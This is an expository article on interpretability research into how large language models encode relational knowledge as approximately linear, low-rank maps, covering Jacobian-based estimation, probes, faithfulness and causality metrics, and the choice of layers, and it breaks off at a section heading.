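# Low-rank structure of relational knowledge in large language models

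## Relations, hidden states and rank

Relational knowledge is the information a language model uses to complete statements that link two things, such as a musician and an instrument, a country and its capital, or an adjective and its superlative. To complete a statement, the model turns a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the first thing into another vector, which it uses to pick the next word. For many relations, multiplying by one matrix and adding one vector reproduces this step fairly well. Often a small fraction of the matrix's dimensions accounts for most of its effect, which means that the matrix has low rank or is close to one that does.

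*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual example, the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet". In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the vector for "Miles Davis" has 4,096 numbers. The model also uses these numbers to recall his birthplace and whatever else it can about him. How many directions among them does it need to reach "trumpet"? A direction is a weighted sum of all 4,096 numbers with fixed weights, so a relation with only ten directions may still draw on every number.

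### Tokens, layers and hidden states

These models are all transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (a small network that works on one position at a time) adds more. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is that token's hidden state, and its length is the same in every layer. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) worked with two models of modest size. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers.

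After the last layer, the decoder head turns the hidden state at the final position into a prediction. It holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Write f(x) for the last hidden state after the text x, and g(y) for the decoder head's vector for token y. The probability of y is then

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The token whose vector has the largest dot product with f(x) comes out first. An approximation of f(x) can be wrong in many of its 4,096 numbers and still produce the right word, as long as "trumpet" keeps the highest score. This slack helps every approximation in the field, and low-rank ones in particular.

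Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Hernandez and colleagues take the subject's hidden state, s, at the last token of the name, "Davis", after some intermediate layer. The output state, o, is the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, here at "the", from which the decoder head reads the first token of the object. On their account s already holds what the model needs by about the halfway point, because the earlier layers have added the subject's attributes to it, a process they call enrichment. What remains is the step from s to o. The layers in between are far from linear, and yet the hypothesis is

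o ≈ W s + b,

with one matrix W and one vector b for all subjects of the relation.

### A relation as a matrix or as an added vector

People represented relations as matrices before transformers existed. In *Learning distributed representations of concepts using linear relational embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) proposed representing concepts as vectors and relations as matrices, so that multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix gives approximately the vector of the related concept. They named this method linear relational embedding (LRE).

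Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest case is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting starts again after 9. Their technical report of the same title (2000) puts the ten digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and represents "+3" as a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7. A training procedure given 70 of the 90 possible triples found an equivalent arrangement in two dimensions and then completed all 90.

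Two dimensions were too few for a harder case, a pair of family trees with 112 triples. The procedure gave some married couples identical vectors. This worked for the relations they shared, since husband and wife have the same children, nephews and nieces, but it meant that the "spouse" matrix could not separate a person from his or her spouse. The two-dimensional solution made 14 errors, and a third dimension removed them all. In this early work, the researchers chose the number of dimensions, and training fitted the vectors and matrices together. In a language model, the vectors already exist, with thousands of numbers each, and researchers have to find out how many of those dimensions a relation uses.

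The alternative is to treat a relation as a vector that one adds. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, noticed that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same offset in the word vectors of a small neural language model. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", they computed

y = x(king) − x(man) + x(woman)

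and looked for the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of y. The result lies very close to "queen". *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) labels the two traditions multiplicative and additive.

The formula W s + b covers both linear maps and offsets. Setting b to zero gives Paccanaro and Hinton's scheme. Setting W to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives s + b, a pure offset. Hernandez and colleagues use this version as one of their baselines and call it Translation.

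### Rank and singular values in a small matrix

A network's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, is one source for W. Write F for the model's computation from s to o. The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian says how fast the i-th output number changes when the j-th input number changes. A toy network with two numbers in and two out shows how this works:

F(x, y) = (x² + y², 0.08x − 0.06y).

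At the point (3, 4) the output is (25, 0), and the Jacobian W has the rows (6, 8) and (0.08, −0.06). Near that point F is approximately W s + b, with b = F(3, 4) − W(3, 4) = (−25, 0). At (3.1, 4) the true first output is 25.61 and the linear approximation gives 25.6. Farther away, at (6, 8), the true value is 100 and the approximation gives 75. A language model with a nearly linear step from subject to object would not show this growing error, so whether one W works for subjects far apart has to be tested.

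The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it reads from and writes to. The singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, finds those directions for any matrix W. It matches each input direction (a column of V) with an output direction (a column of U) and a singular value (on the diagonal of Σ), which is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector when mapping it from the input direction to the output direction. The two rows of the toy matrix are perpendicular (6 × 0.08 − 8 × 0.06 = 0), so its singular values are the lengths of the rows, 10 and 0.1. The matrix maps the input direction (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the input direction (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 0.1).

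Truncation keeps the largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Truncated to rank one, the toy matrix has the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. The output for the input (2, 1) changes from (20, 0.1) to (20, 0). Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* that the matrix for one relation in GPT-J has more than 16 million entries. Storing a version truncated to rank 100 takes about 819,000 numbers, or 5% of that.

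Strictly speaking, the toy matrix has rank two, because 0.1 is not zero. A Jacobian measured in a real network will also rarely have a singular value of exactly zero. When researchers call such a map low-rank, they mean that truncating it to a few directions barely changes some score, such as the share of correct answers. The rank they report depends on which score they use and how large a drop they accept.

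The size of a singular value can also be misleading. For example, the full matrix sends two subjects at (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) to (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), but the truncated matrix sends both to (10, 0) because the subjects differ only along the direction with the small singular value. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each direction, but only a test on the model's answers can show whether a relation's subjects differ along that direction and whether the difference changes the answer.

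Inverting the map gives its smallest singular values the largest effect. Suppose someone wants to edit a subject's hidden state so that the output moves by (5, 0.5), where the 0.5 is measurement noise. The exact inverse of the toy matrix divides by the singular values, so it multiplies the first component by 0.1 and the second by 10. The resulting edit is (4.3, −2.6), nearly all of which is a response to the noise. A low-rank pseudo-inverse inverts only the large singular value and gives (0.3, 0.4). Hernandez and colleagues use such a pseudo-inverse for this reason when they change a model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar".

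### Rank, flat dimension and intrinsic dimension

Rank is a property of a map, while two other numbers, both called "dimension", are properties of a set of hidden states. All three can differ in the same model.

Suppose a model represented Paccanaro and Hinton's ten digits as points on a circle in its 4,096-dimensional hidden states. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but the smallest flat subspace containing it is a two-dimensional plane. The rank of a relation's matrix depends on the relation. A matrix that rotates the plane by 108 degrees and maps all perpendicular directions to zero has rank two. A matrix whose output depends only on how far right of the centre a digit lies has rank one. The identity matrix, which leaves each digit where it is, has rank 4,096.

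*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports curved sets of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents the number of characters in a line of text on low-dimensional curved surfaces. The intrinsic dimension of larger samples of hidden states is also small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in six models whose hidden states have 768 to 2,048 numbers, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 in models whose hidden states have 768 to 4,096.

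*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) measures the flat dimension of the hidden states as the number of principal directions needed to account for 99% of their variance. This number grew in proportion to the width of the model, while the intrinsic dimension stayed level. The flat dimension also depends on how it is calculated. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) uses both the 99% cutoff and the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variances are 90, 9 and 1, the cutoff gives two dimensions and the participation ratio gives about 1.2.

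The intrinsic dimension of hidden states does not determine the matrix rank a relation needs. Hidden states on a curved surface with an intrinsic dimension of 20 may span hundreds of linearly independent directions, while a matrix of rank 20 can use only 20, so it may be unable to carry some relations. Even when hidden states span 500 directions, a relation may use only three of them.

### What changes when layers add to a running state

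A transformer layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Over several layers at one position, the output is o = s + u(s), where u(s) is the total that the layers have added. The Jacobian of o is then W = I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of u. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions and u depends on only ten directions of s, so that J has rank ten. W leaves any vector perpendicular to those ten directions unchanged, so its rank is at least 4,086. W therefore has nearly full rank even though the layers' contribution, W − I = J, has rank ten.

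W and W − I differ by the identity matrix, so their ranks add up to at least 4,096 and cannot both be low.

Whether to measure the rank of W or of W − I depends on the positions of the two states. In "Miles Davis plays the", s is at "Davis" and o is at "the". The running state at "the" does not include s as a term, so information about Davis reaches it only through attention heads. The Jacobian from s to o therefore has no built-in identity, and W itself may have low rank. Hernandez and colleagues also tried bare prompts, in which the answer directly follows the name ("Roger Federer tennis"). There s and o share a position, so W includes the identity, and truncating W discards some of the plain copying along with the relation. A pure offset is the extreme case. Its W is the identity, with rank 4,096, while W − I has rank zero, so measuring only the rank of W would make the simplest possible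 relation look like the most complex.

### The data set of 47 relations

Most measurements of this kind use a data set that Hernandez and colleagues assembled. It has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject–object pairs, and each relation has a prompt template such as "[subject] plays the". Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the other factual relations come from CounterFact, an earlier test set for editing facts in models. The team wrote the remaining 21 relations itself.

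| Category | Relations | Pairs | Pairs that GPT-J completes correctly | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | person plays instrument, country capital city |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | fruit outside color, task done by tool |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | verb past tense, word first letter |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | occupation gender, name religion |

The bias relations record stereotyped associations, such as "doctor" with "man". Christ and colleagues later extended the set to 79 relations, many of which deliberately overlap in meaning. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) kept the 28 whose subjects are named entities such as people, countries and companies.

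The relations vary widely in size. "Person mother" has 994 pairs and "name gender" has 19. Hernandez and colleagues use eight of the 19 names as prompt examples, which leaves 11 to test, so a single name changes the score by nine percentage points. They also test each model only on the pairs it completes correctly. GPT-J correctly completes about 183 of the "person mother" pairs and LLaMA-13B about 614, so the two models' scores on this relation cover different sets of people and are only partly comparable.

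If only the first token of the answer is scored, a map can score well on some relations by producing the same word nearly every time. For the relation between people and their universities, Rohweder and colleagues found that the first token their model produced was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects. First-token scoring also led Hernandez and colleagues to drop the two relations whose answers are years when they tested LLaMA-13B, because that model splits years into single digits.

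The number of different answers matters most for rank. "Landmark on continent" has 947 landmarks and an average of 189 landmarks per answer, which means about five answers. The differences between five points span at most four dimensions, so a matrix of rank four could in principle separate the answers in any model, however richly that model represents landmarks. "Name gender" has two answers, so rank one could be enough. "Person father" has close to one answer per subject and hundreds of answers, so the data alone don't limit its rank as tightly.

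## Estimating the linear map for a relation

A trained language model has no single matrix for the relation "plays the instrument", so measuring the rank of such a matrix requires estimating it first. Hernandez and colleagues take derivatives of the model at eight examples and average them. Valer and colleagues instead train a small probe on the model's answer probabilities. The two methods need different amounts of data and sometimes give different results about whether a relation is linear.

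### The Jacobian at eight examples

Hernandez and colleagues draw eight subject–object pairs of a relation at random. Each pair takes a turn as the query, and the other seven stand in front of it as complete statements. In one of the eight prompts, GPT-J might read seven lines like "Cat Stevens plays the guitar" and then "Miles Davis plays the". The seven lines make it more likely that the model continues with an instrument and not with some other plausible word. The procedure for each prompt i has three steps:

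1. Run the model and record s_i, the hidden state at the subject's last token after a chosen layer, and the output state o_i.
2. Compute J_i, the Jacobian of o_i with respect to s_i, while the rest of the prompt stays the same.
3. Compute b_i = o_i − J_i s_i, so that the line J_i s + b_i passes exactly through o_i when s = s_i.

The estimate for the relation is the average over the eight prompts:

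W = (1/8) Σ J_i and b = (1/8) Σ b_i.

A grid search picks the layer for each relation.

Averaging the Jacobians from individual subjects is justified if the model's map from subject to object has the form F(s) = W s + b + ε(s), where the error ε and its derivative both average to zero over the subjects. The errors in the individual Jacobians then tend to cancel. If those errors are all in the same direction, averaging over more examples won't remove them.

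Eight was the largest number of examples that fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics card with GPT-J, and for most relations the scores level off after about five. The team repeated the procedure 24 times with different draws of examples and reported the mean. The wording of the prompt matters little. For capital cities, the team tried four phrasings, one of them a question, and the map agreed with GPT-J on between 84% and 87% of answers.

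Computing a full Jacobian for GPT-J takes 4,096 backward passes through the model, one for each output number. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this by computing only the product of J_i with a given vector, which takes a small constant number of passes. This product is enough to predict answers, but finding all the singular values still requires the full matrix.

### Why the slope comes out too small

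The average Jacobian tends to point the right way but moves the output too little. Hernandez and colleagues checked this on pairs of subjects, by comparing the true change in the output state with the change that W predicts in the same direction:

ratio = |F(s₂) − F(s₁)| / (u · W(s₂ − s₁)),

where u is the unit vector along the true change. A ratio of one would mean that W has the right slope. They report averages of about 2.5 for the sport an athlete plays, 3.1 for the class an object belongs to, 4.2 for capital cities and 4.3 for the birthplace a name suggests.

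"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" points to layer normalisation as a likely reason the average Jacobian underestimates changes in the output. The model rescales each hidden state to a standard size before a layer uses it, so making the hidden state longer has almost no effect on what follows. A toy version in two dimensions divides each vector by its own length, which leaves the two subjects (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. The Jacobian at (1, 0) has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), because a step to the right only changes the length and the division undoes it. At (0, 1) the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0). The average of the two is half the identity matrix. Going from the first subject to the second changes the true output by (−1, 1), but the average Jacobian predicts half that change, (−0.5, 0.5). Each Jacobian is correct at its own point, but neither captures how a long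 sideways step changes the vector's direction. It is unknown how much of the measured gap in GPT-J comes from normalisation.

The remedy is a scale factor β, usually greater than one:

LRE(s) = β W s + b.

Hernandez and colleagues use one β for each language model. In GPT-J, agreement with the model, averaged over all relations, rose from 43% at β = 1 to 59% at β = 2. It stayed near that level as β increased further, then fell to 52% at β = 5. They chose 2.25 because their two measures of quality agreed best there. This value is lower than all four measured ratios, so it leaves the slope below its true size, but β only has to be large enough for the right token to come out first.

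Rohweder and colleagues rearrange the formula in a way that makes the role of β easier to see:

β W s + b_β = mean of F(s_i) + β × mean of J_i(s − s_i).

The first term, which they call the anchor, is the average output for the example subjects. Only the second term depends on the new subject s. If β is too small, the anchor dominates and the map produces nearly the same word for every subject. Their b_β is the average of F(s_i) − β J_i s_i, while the b of Hernandez and colleagues does not change with β. For a given β, the two versions therefore differ by a vector that is the same for all subjects. Even at β = 3 in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the subject term β W s was shorter than the constant b_β, with about 0.8 times its length for two relations about countries and 0.4 to 0.6 times for two about athletes.

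### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which the map and the model put the same token first. Write D(o)_t for the score that the decoder head gives to token t when it reads the state o. A subject counts as a success if

argmax_t D(β W s + b)_t = argmax_t D(F(s, c))_t,

where c is the rest of the prompt and argmax_t means the token with the highest score.

A map could pass this test without describing anything the model does, if it happened to pick up information that the model carries but never uses for the answer. Causality tests for this with an edit. Take two subjects of the same relation, Miles Davis with output state o and Cat Stevens with output state o′. If the map is right, the change in the subject's hidden state that turns one output into the other is

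Δs = W†(o′ − o),

where W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, whose rank the team chooses for each relation. They replace s with s + Δs at the token "Davis", let the remaining layers run as usual, and count a success if the model's first choice is now "guitar". The bias b has dropped out of the formula because it is the same for both subjects. Strict algebra would also divide Δs by β, but Hernandez and colleagues found that the larger edit works better and leave the division out.

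Such edits can carry over into the text that follows. After an edit from "Apple" to "Google", GPT-J completed "Siri was created by" with Google and then mentioned Siri's success within Google Maps. As an upper bound, the team also replaced Davis's hidden state with Stevens's own. For the relations they plotted, the computed edit did about as well at every layer. Inserting the output state o′, or the decoder head's vector for "guitar", at the subject's position gave different results, so the edit does more than write the answer into the prompt.

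Studies differ in what they measure faithfulness against. Hernandez and colleagues compare the map's output with the model's own answer and keep only subjects that the model gets right, so the model's answer is also the correct one. Christ and colleagues compare the output with the correct object. Without the filter, the two scores can differ widely. For example, GPT-J gives the listed occupation for about 132 of 821 people, so a map that copied GPT-J perfectly would score 100% against the model and about 16% against the correct answers. The low score would result from GPT-J's errors and would not be evidence for or against linearity.

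The map can also recover the true answer when the model's output is false. Hernandez and colleagues built 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, for instance that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same statement a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of cases. When the team applied the relation's map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases. In a variant that stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3% for the model's output and 63% for the map. If the target were the model's output on these prompts, nearly all of the map's correct answers would count as errors.

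Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied models throughout training. They preferred causality to faithfulness as a metric because a model early in training may produce the same token for nearly every subject, which inflates faithfulness. They also excluded the relation "landmark on continent", where 74% of the answers are Antarctica.

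### Results for GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues list 46 relations for GPT-J, 22 of which have a faithfulness above 60%. The table shows some relations from across the range, with the number of different answers for each in the data set. The last column shows the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues later measured in OLMo-3-7B.

| Relation | Different answers | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
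|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Verb past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Country largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Country capital city | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Person plays pro sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Person plays instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Country currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Landmark on continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
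| Star constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Company headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Person mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Person father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Company CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Faithfulness is lowest for the relations with hundreds of names as answers, but the number of answers can't be the whole explanation, since the past tense relation has 76 answers and a faithfulness of 95%. No linear method the team tried got above 6% on company CEO at any layer, although GPT-J names the right CEO for dozens of companies.

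Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. For country currency, causality is 0.98 and faithfulness is only 0.58. This may be partly because the edit is an easier test of W. The bias cancels, and the model's own nonlinear layers complete the computation after the edit, so Δs only has to move the subject representation roughly to the right place. Across relations, the two measures still have a correlation of 0.84 when the team chooses the layer and rank that give the best causality.

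The paper compares the map with four simpler ones. The identity baseline applies the decoder head directly to s, as if s already encoded the answer. The translation baseline adds to s the average of o − s over the examples. The third baseline is an ordinary linear regression from s to o, fitted on the same eight pairs. The fourth uses the Jacobian procedure but starts from the raw embedding of the subject's token, before any layer has run. The Jacobian map outperformed all four in each category of relations: factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias.

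The raw-embedding result is evidence for enrichment, since the same procedure does much worse before the early layers have run. The weak result for translation means that adding a vector is not enough for most relations. The regression result is harder to interpret because eight pairs can determine what W does to at most eight directions out of 4,096, whereas each Jacobian contains the response to all of them. A regression on so few pairs was bound to do poorly, and the comparison doesn't show how one with thousands of pairs would do.

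The maps fitted on eight-line prompts also did about as well when s came from a prompt that contained only the subject's name. This suggests that the model adds most of these attributes whether or not anyone has asked about them.

A relation that is close to linear in one model is often, but not always, close to linear in another. Across relations, GPT-J's faithfulness scores have a rank correlation of 0.85 with GPT-2-XL's and 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's. The rank correlation between GPT-2-XL's and LLaMA-13B's scores is 0.58.

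### Replications and variants of the Jacobian method

Scores still vary widely between relations in newer models. Rohweder and colleagues fitted maps in seven models, the largest of them Qwen3.8 27B, and published scores for each relation in OLMo-3-7B. Capital and largest city score the same in OLMo-3-7B as in GPT-J, and fathers and CEOs still score very low, but instruments and company headquarters rise by about 30 percentage points. The two columns are not strictly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues keep subjects that the model gets wrong. They also choose the layer and β for each relation from 36 combinations, using the same subjects that they then score, which favours the map.

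The first faithfulness scores for presidents' birth years and election years were perfect, but this was an artefact of the model's tokenizer, which makes the space before a number a separate token. The map had matched the model only in predicting that space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered faithfulness to 74% and 79%.

A further test included countries outside the original data set. All 22 countries in this test have a capital that is not their largest city, and OLMo-3-7B correctly names both cities for each. The map gave the correct capital for seven of the nine countries in the data set but only five of the 13 new ones, which texts mention less often. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam it repeated the country's name, and for Morocco it gave Paris. The published scores for country relations may therefore partly reflect how well known the countries in the data set are.

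Merullo and colleagues refitted the maps for 25 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, with a separate β for each relation. They did not require the model to answer the eight examples correctly, and found that examples it answered incorrectly worked just as well. The Jacobian measures how the output responds to the subject, so computing it does not require the correct answer. Dropping the requirement also let them use the same eight examples for every model and every stage of training.

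The bias matters less for some relations than others. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* dropped b and multiplied s by the average Jacobian alone, in GPT-J and Llama-7b. For morphology, such as plurals and verb forms, this did nearly as well as the full formula. The study did not test causality.

Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian at a given input by that input does not give the model's output, which is why b is needed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) changes the derivative so that the product matches the output exactly. It freezes the nonlinear terms in the normalisation, activation and attention steps at their values for that input, then differentiates. In the toy example above, freezing the length at one gives the identity matrix for both subjects, so the predicted change is exactly right. In a real model, however, the frozen matrices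 differ for every input, so an exact match on one sentence does not show whether a whole relation shares a map.

In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar frozen map carries over from one subject to another. They linearise the whole model in this way, average the result over three examples of a relation, and apply it to new subjects. In Pythia-1B, this map matched the model's answer more often than the Jacobian map did on most of the relations they examined. Both maps were close to chance on the typical age of people in an occupation. The Jacobian map was also averaged over only three examples, fewer than the five or so at which its scores level off in GPT-J. The new method has been limited to models of about a billion parameters because of the memory it needs. It is still unknown whether freezing would also match the model's answer more often in larger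 models with eight examples.

### A probe that needs no Jacobian

Valer and colleagues ask whether a linear function of a hidden state can reproduce the model's probabilities over a short list of answers. Their inputs are whole sentences. For the sentence "Yesterday, we watched a movie", the question might be its tense, and the list "past", "present" and "future". They run the model twice. The first run has the sentence alone and gives a hidden state f(s) at a chosen layer. The second run adds the question and gives the model's probabilities p(y | s, q), which they rescale so that the listed answers sum to one. The probe has one weight vector w_y and one number b_y for each answer y:

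p̂(y | s) = exp(w_y · f(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · f(s) + b_y′),

where the sum runs over the listed answers y′. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the model's:

d = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_y p(y | s_i, q) log [p(y | s_i, q) / p̂(y | s_i)].

The divergence is zero only if the probe gives the model's exact probabilities for all N sentences. For example, suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them a probability of 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.02 if the probe gives that answer 83%, and about 0.23 if the probe gives it 60%.

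Matching probabilities is a stricter test than faithfulness, which only requires matching the first choice. The team also trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to match only the first choice of Llama-3.1-8B. On tense, it agreed with the model about as well as the probe did, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall and is at most 1). But its divergence was 0.76, against 0.02 for the probe.

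The four data sets cover the language a sentence is written in, its tense, whether it states an opinion or a fact, and whether it is true. The probe is trained on 80% of the sentences and tested on the rest. The results below are for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The control is the same probe with the hidden states shuffled among the sentences.

| Data set | Sentences | Possible answers | Agreement with the model (F1) | Divergence | Divergence of the control |
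|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9,542 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 2.04 |
| Tense | 10,000 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Subjectivity | 8,090 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Truth | 9,123 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Llama is poor at recognising opinions. Its F1 score against the human labels is 0.63, slightly below the score from always choosing the more common label. But the probe predicts Llama's answers, both right and wrong, with an F1 of 0.88, which scoring only against the human labels would not have shown.

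Results are weaker for Gemma-2-2B. On tense, the probe still matches the model's first choice with an F1 above 0.90, but the divergence is 0.23. F1 and divergence are 0.90 and 0.42 on truth, and 0.62 and 2.19 on language. On subjectivity, the probe finds nothing.

A low divergence can be trivial. If a model gives the same probabilities for every sentence, a probe can match them with all its weights at zero and the right biases. Valer and colleagues check for this with a collapse score:

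1 − H(average of the predictions) + average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy, on a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal probabilities. A model that answers "true" with certainty to every sentence scores 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. So does one that always gives 50% to each answer, with 1 − 1 + 1. A model that is certain of "true" for half the sentences and of "false" for the other half scores 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and that is the case in which a probe has the most to predict. Gemma's score on subjectivity is 0.91, so a good fit there would have meant little anyway.

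For tense, the collapse score is 0.57 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma, which means that Gemma's answers are nearly certain and vary much more from sentence to sentence. A probe for Gemma therefore has more variation to predict, and its errors are penalized heavily. Some of the difference between the two tense results (0.02 and 0.23) probably comes from this rather than from how linearly the two models encode tense.

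### Choosing an estimator

Valer and colleagues also fitted Jacobian maps to their four data sets and concluded that the Jacobian method misses linear structure that the probe finds. The maps came close to the probe only on the truth data set, where they did slightly better in Gemma and slightly worse in Llama. But the comparison favoured the probe, which was trained on at least 6,400 sentences per relation, while the Jacobian map used five. The Jacobian map also needed a different prompt, under which Gemma's answers to the language question were heavily skewed towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". In four of the eight combinations of model and data set, the best β was 5, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better. The comparison does show that a hidden state can contain an answer in linear form even when an average of five Jacobians fails to recover it.

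The probe is the better tool when a relation has few possible answers and plenty of text is available. It needs no human labels and takes far less time. Covering all layers took about 40 minutes per relation, while the Jacobian method took about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, or 16 hours for Llama's 32 layers. But the probe needs a weight vector for every possible answer, which rules out relations like "person father", where the answer differs for most people. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in linear form, and Valer and colleagues leave testing whether their probes can steer the model to future work.

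The Jacobian method suits the opposite case, where there are only a handful of examples and the list of answers is open. It gives a map into the model's own output space, which can be inverted for the causal test. Its failures are harder to interpret, because a low score can mean that the relation is not linear, that the slope or the layer was wrong, or that the model's response near the eight examples is not typical. A third option is to fit W and b by training on many known pairs, as Christ and colleagues do for many relations at once. This avoids the slope problem, but because they train toward the correct object, the fitted map combines what the model computes with information learned from the training pairs.

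The probe is also limited as a measure of rank, because the number of possible answers caps its rank regardless of what the model does. Adding the same vector to every w_y leaves the probe's probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the weight vectors affect them. With k answers, at most k − 1 of these differences are linearly independent, which means at most two directions for tense, one for truth and 19 for language. The Jacobian of GPT-J has up to 4,096 nonzero singular values, and the method does not fix in advance how many of them matter.

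## Choosing the layers

To fit a linear map for a relation, a researcher has to choose two layers. The subject layer supplies the subject's hidden state s, and the object layer supplies the state o that the map should reproduce. Hernandez and colleagues keep the object layer at the end of the model and search for the best subject layer. Each pair of layers gives a different matrix with different singular values, so the rank of a relation such as "plays the instrument" is defined only for a particular pair.

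### How a poor layer distorts the rank

If the subject layer is too early, the vector taken there may not identify the subject. Before the first layer, the vector at "Davis" is the same for Miles Davis and Angela Davis, because no attention head has yet brought in the first name. No matrix applied to that vector can give the two people different answers. If the full matrix and its rank-one truncation both score 8%, one dimension would look sufficient in a rank sweep, even though the map fails at every rank.

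A subject layer near the end of the model causes a different problem. In "Miles Davis plays the", the state at "Davis" can influence the state at "the" only through attention heads in later layers. After the last layer no heads remain, so the Jacobian has rank zero. One layer earlier, only the last layer's heads remain. Each head in GPT-J passes on at most 256 numbers, so if only one head attended to the subject, the Jacobian would have rank at most 256 for any relation. A low rank at a late layer may therefore come from the small number of heads that still attend to the subject rather than from a compact encoding of instruments.

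### Subject layers in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers. For the relation between athletes and their sports, Hernandez and colleagues found that the map works from layer 7 to layer 17, after which faithfulness drops sharply. For most of the other relations they plotted, faithfulness also rises up to some layer and then falls.

The collapse depends on the prompt. Faithfulness kept improving in the later layers when bare prompts ("Roger Federer tennis") replaced full ones ("Roger Federer plays the sport of tennis").

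Their proposed explanation is that the hidden state at a name is used both to describe the person and to predict the next token. In the full prompt, the token after "Lionel Messi" is "plays", so his sport isn't immediately useful in the late layers. They suggest that the model switches at some point from describing the subject to predicting the next token, and erases the description in the process. In the bare prompt, the next token is the sport itself, so the two uses don't conflict.

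The comparison fits this hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. In the bare prompt, s and o share a position, so after the last layer they are the same vector and the identity matrix predicts the answer perfectly. Faithfulness must therefore approach 100% at the end of the model, whether or not a switch takes place. The collapse in the full prompt could also occur because attention heads have already copied the sport to the end of the prompt by layer 17. Later changes to the state at "Messi" would then have little effect on the output, so the Jacobian would be small even if that state still contained the sport.

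Trained probes can find information that the model no longer uses, and their results suggest that much of it survives. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found that probes on the subject's last token worked best about 75% of the way through three newer models and only slightly worse at the last layer. This doesn't rule out a switch in GPT-J, but it makes a collapse in the Jacobian map weak evidence that the model has erased information.

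### Why edits stop working earlier

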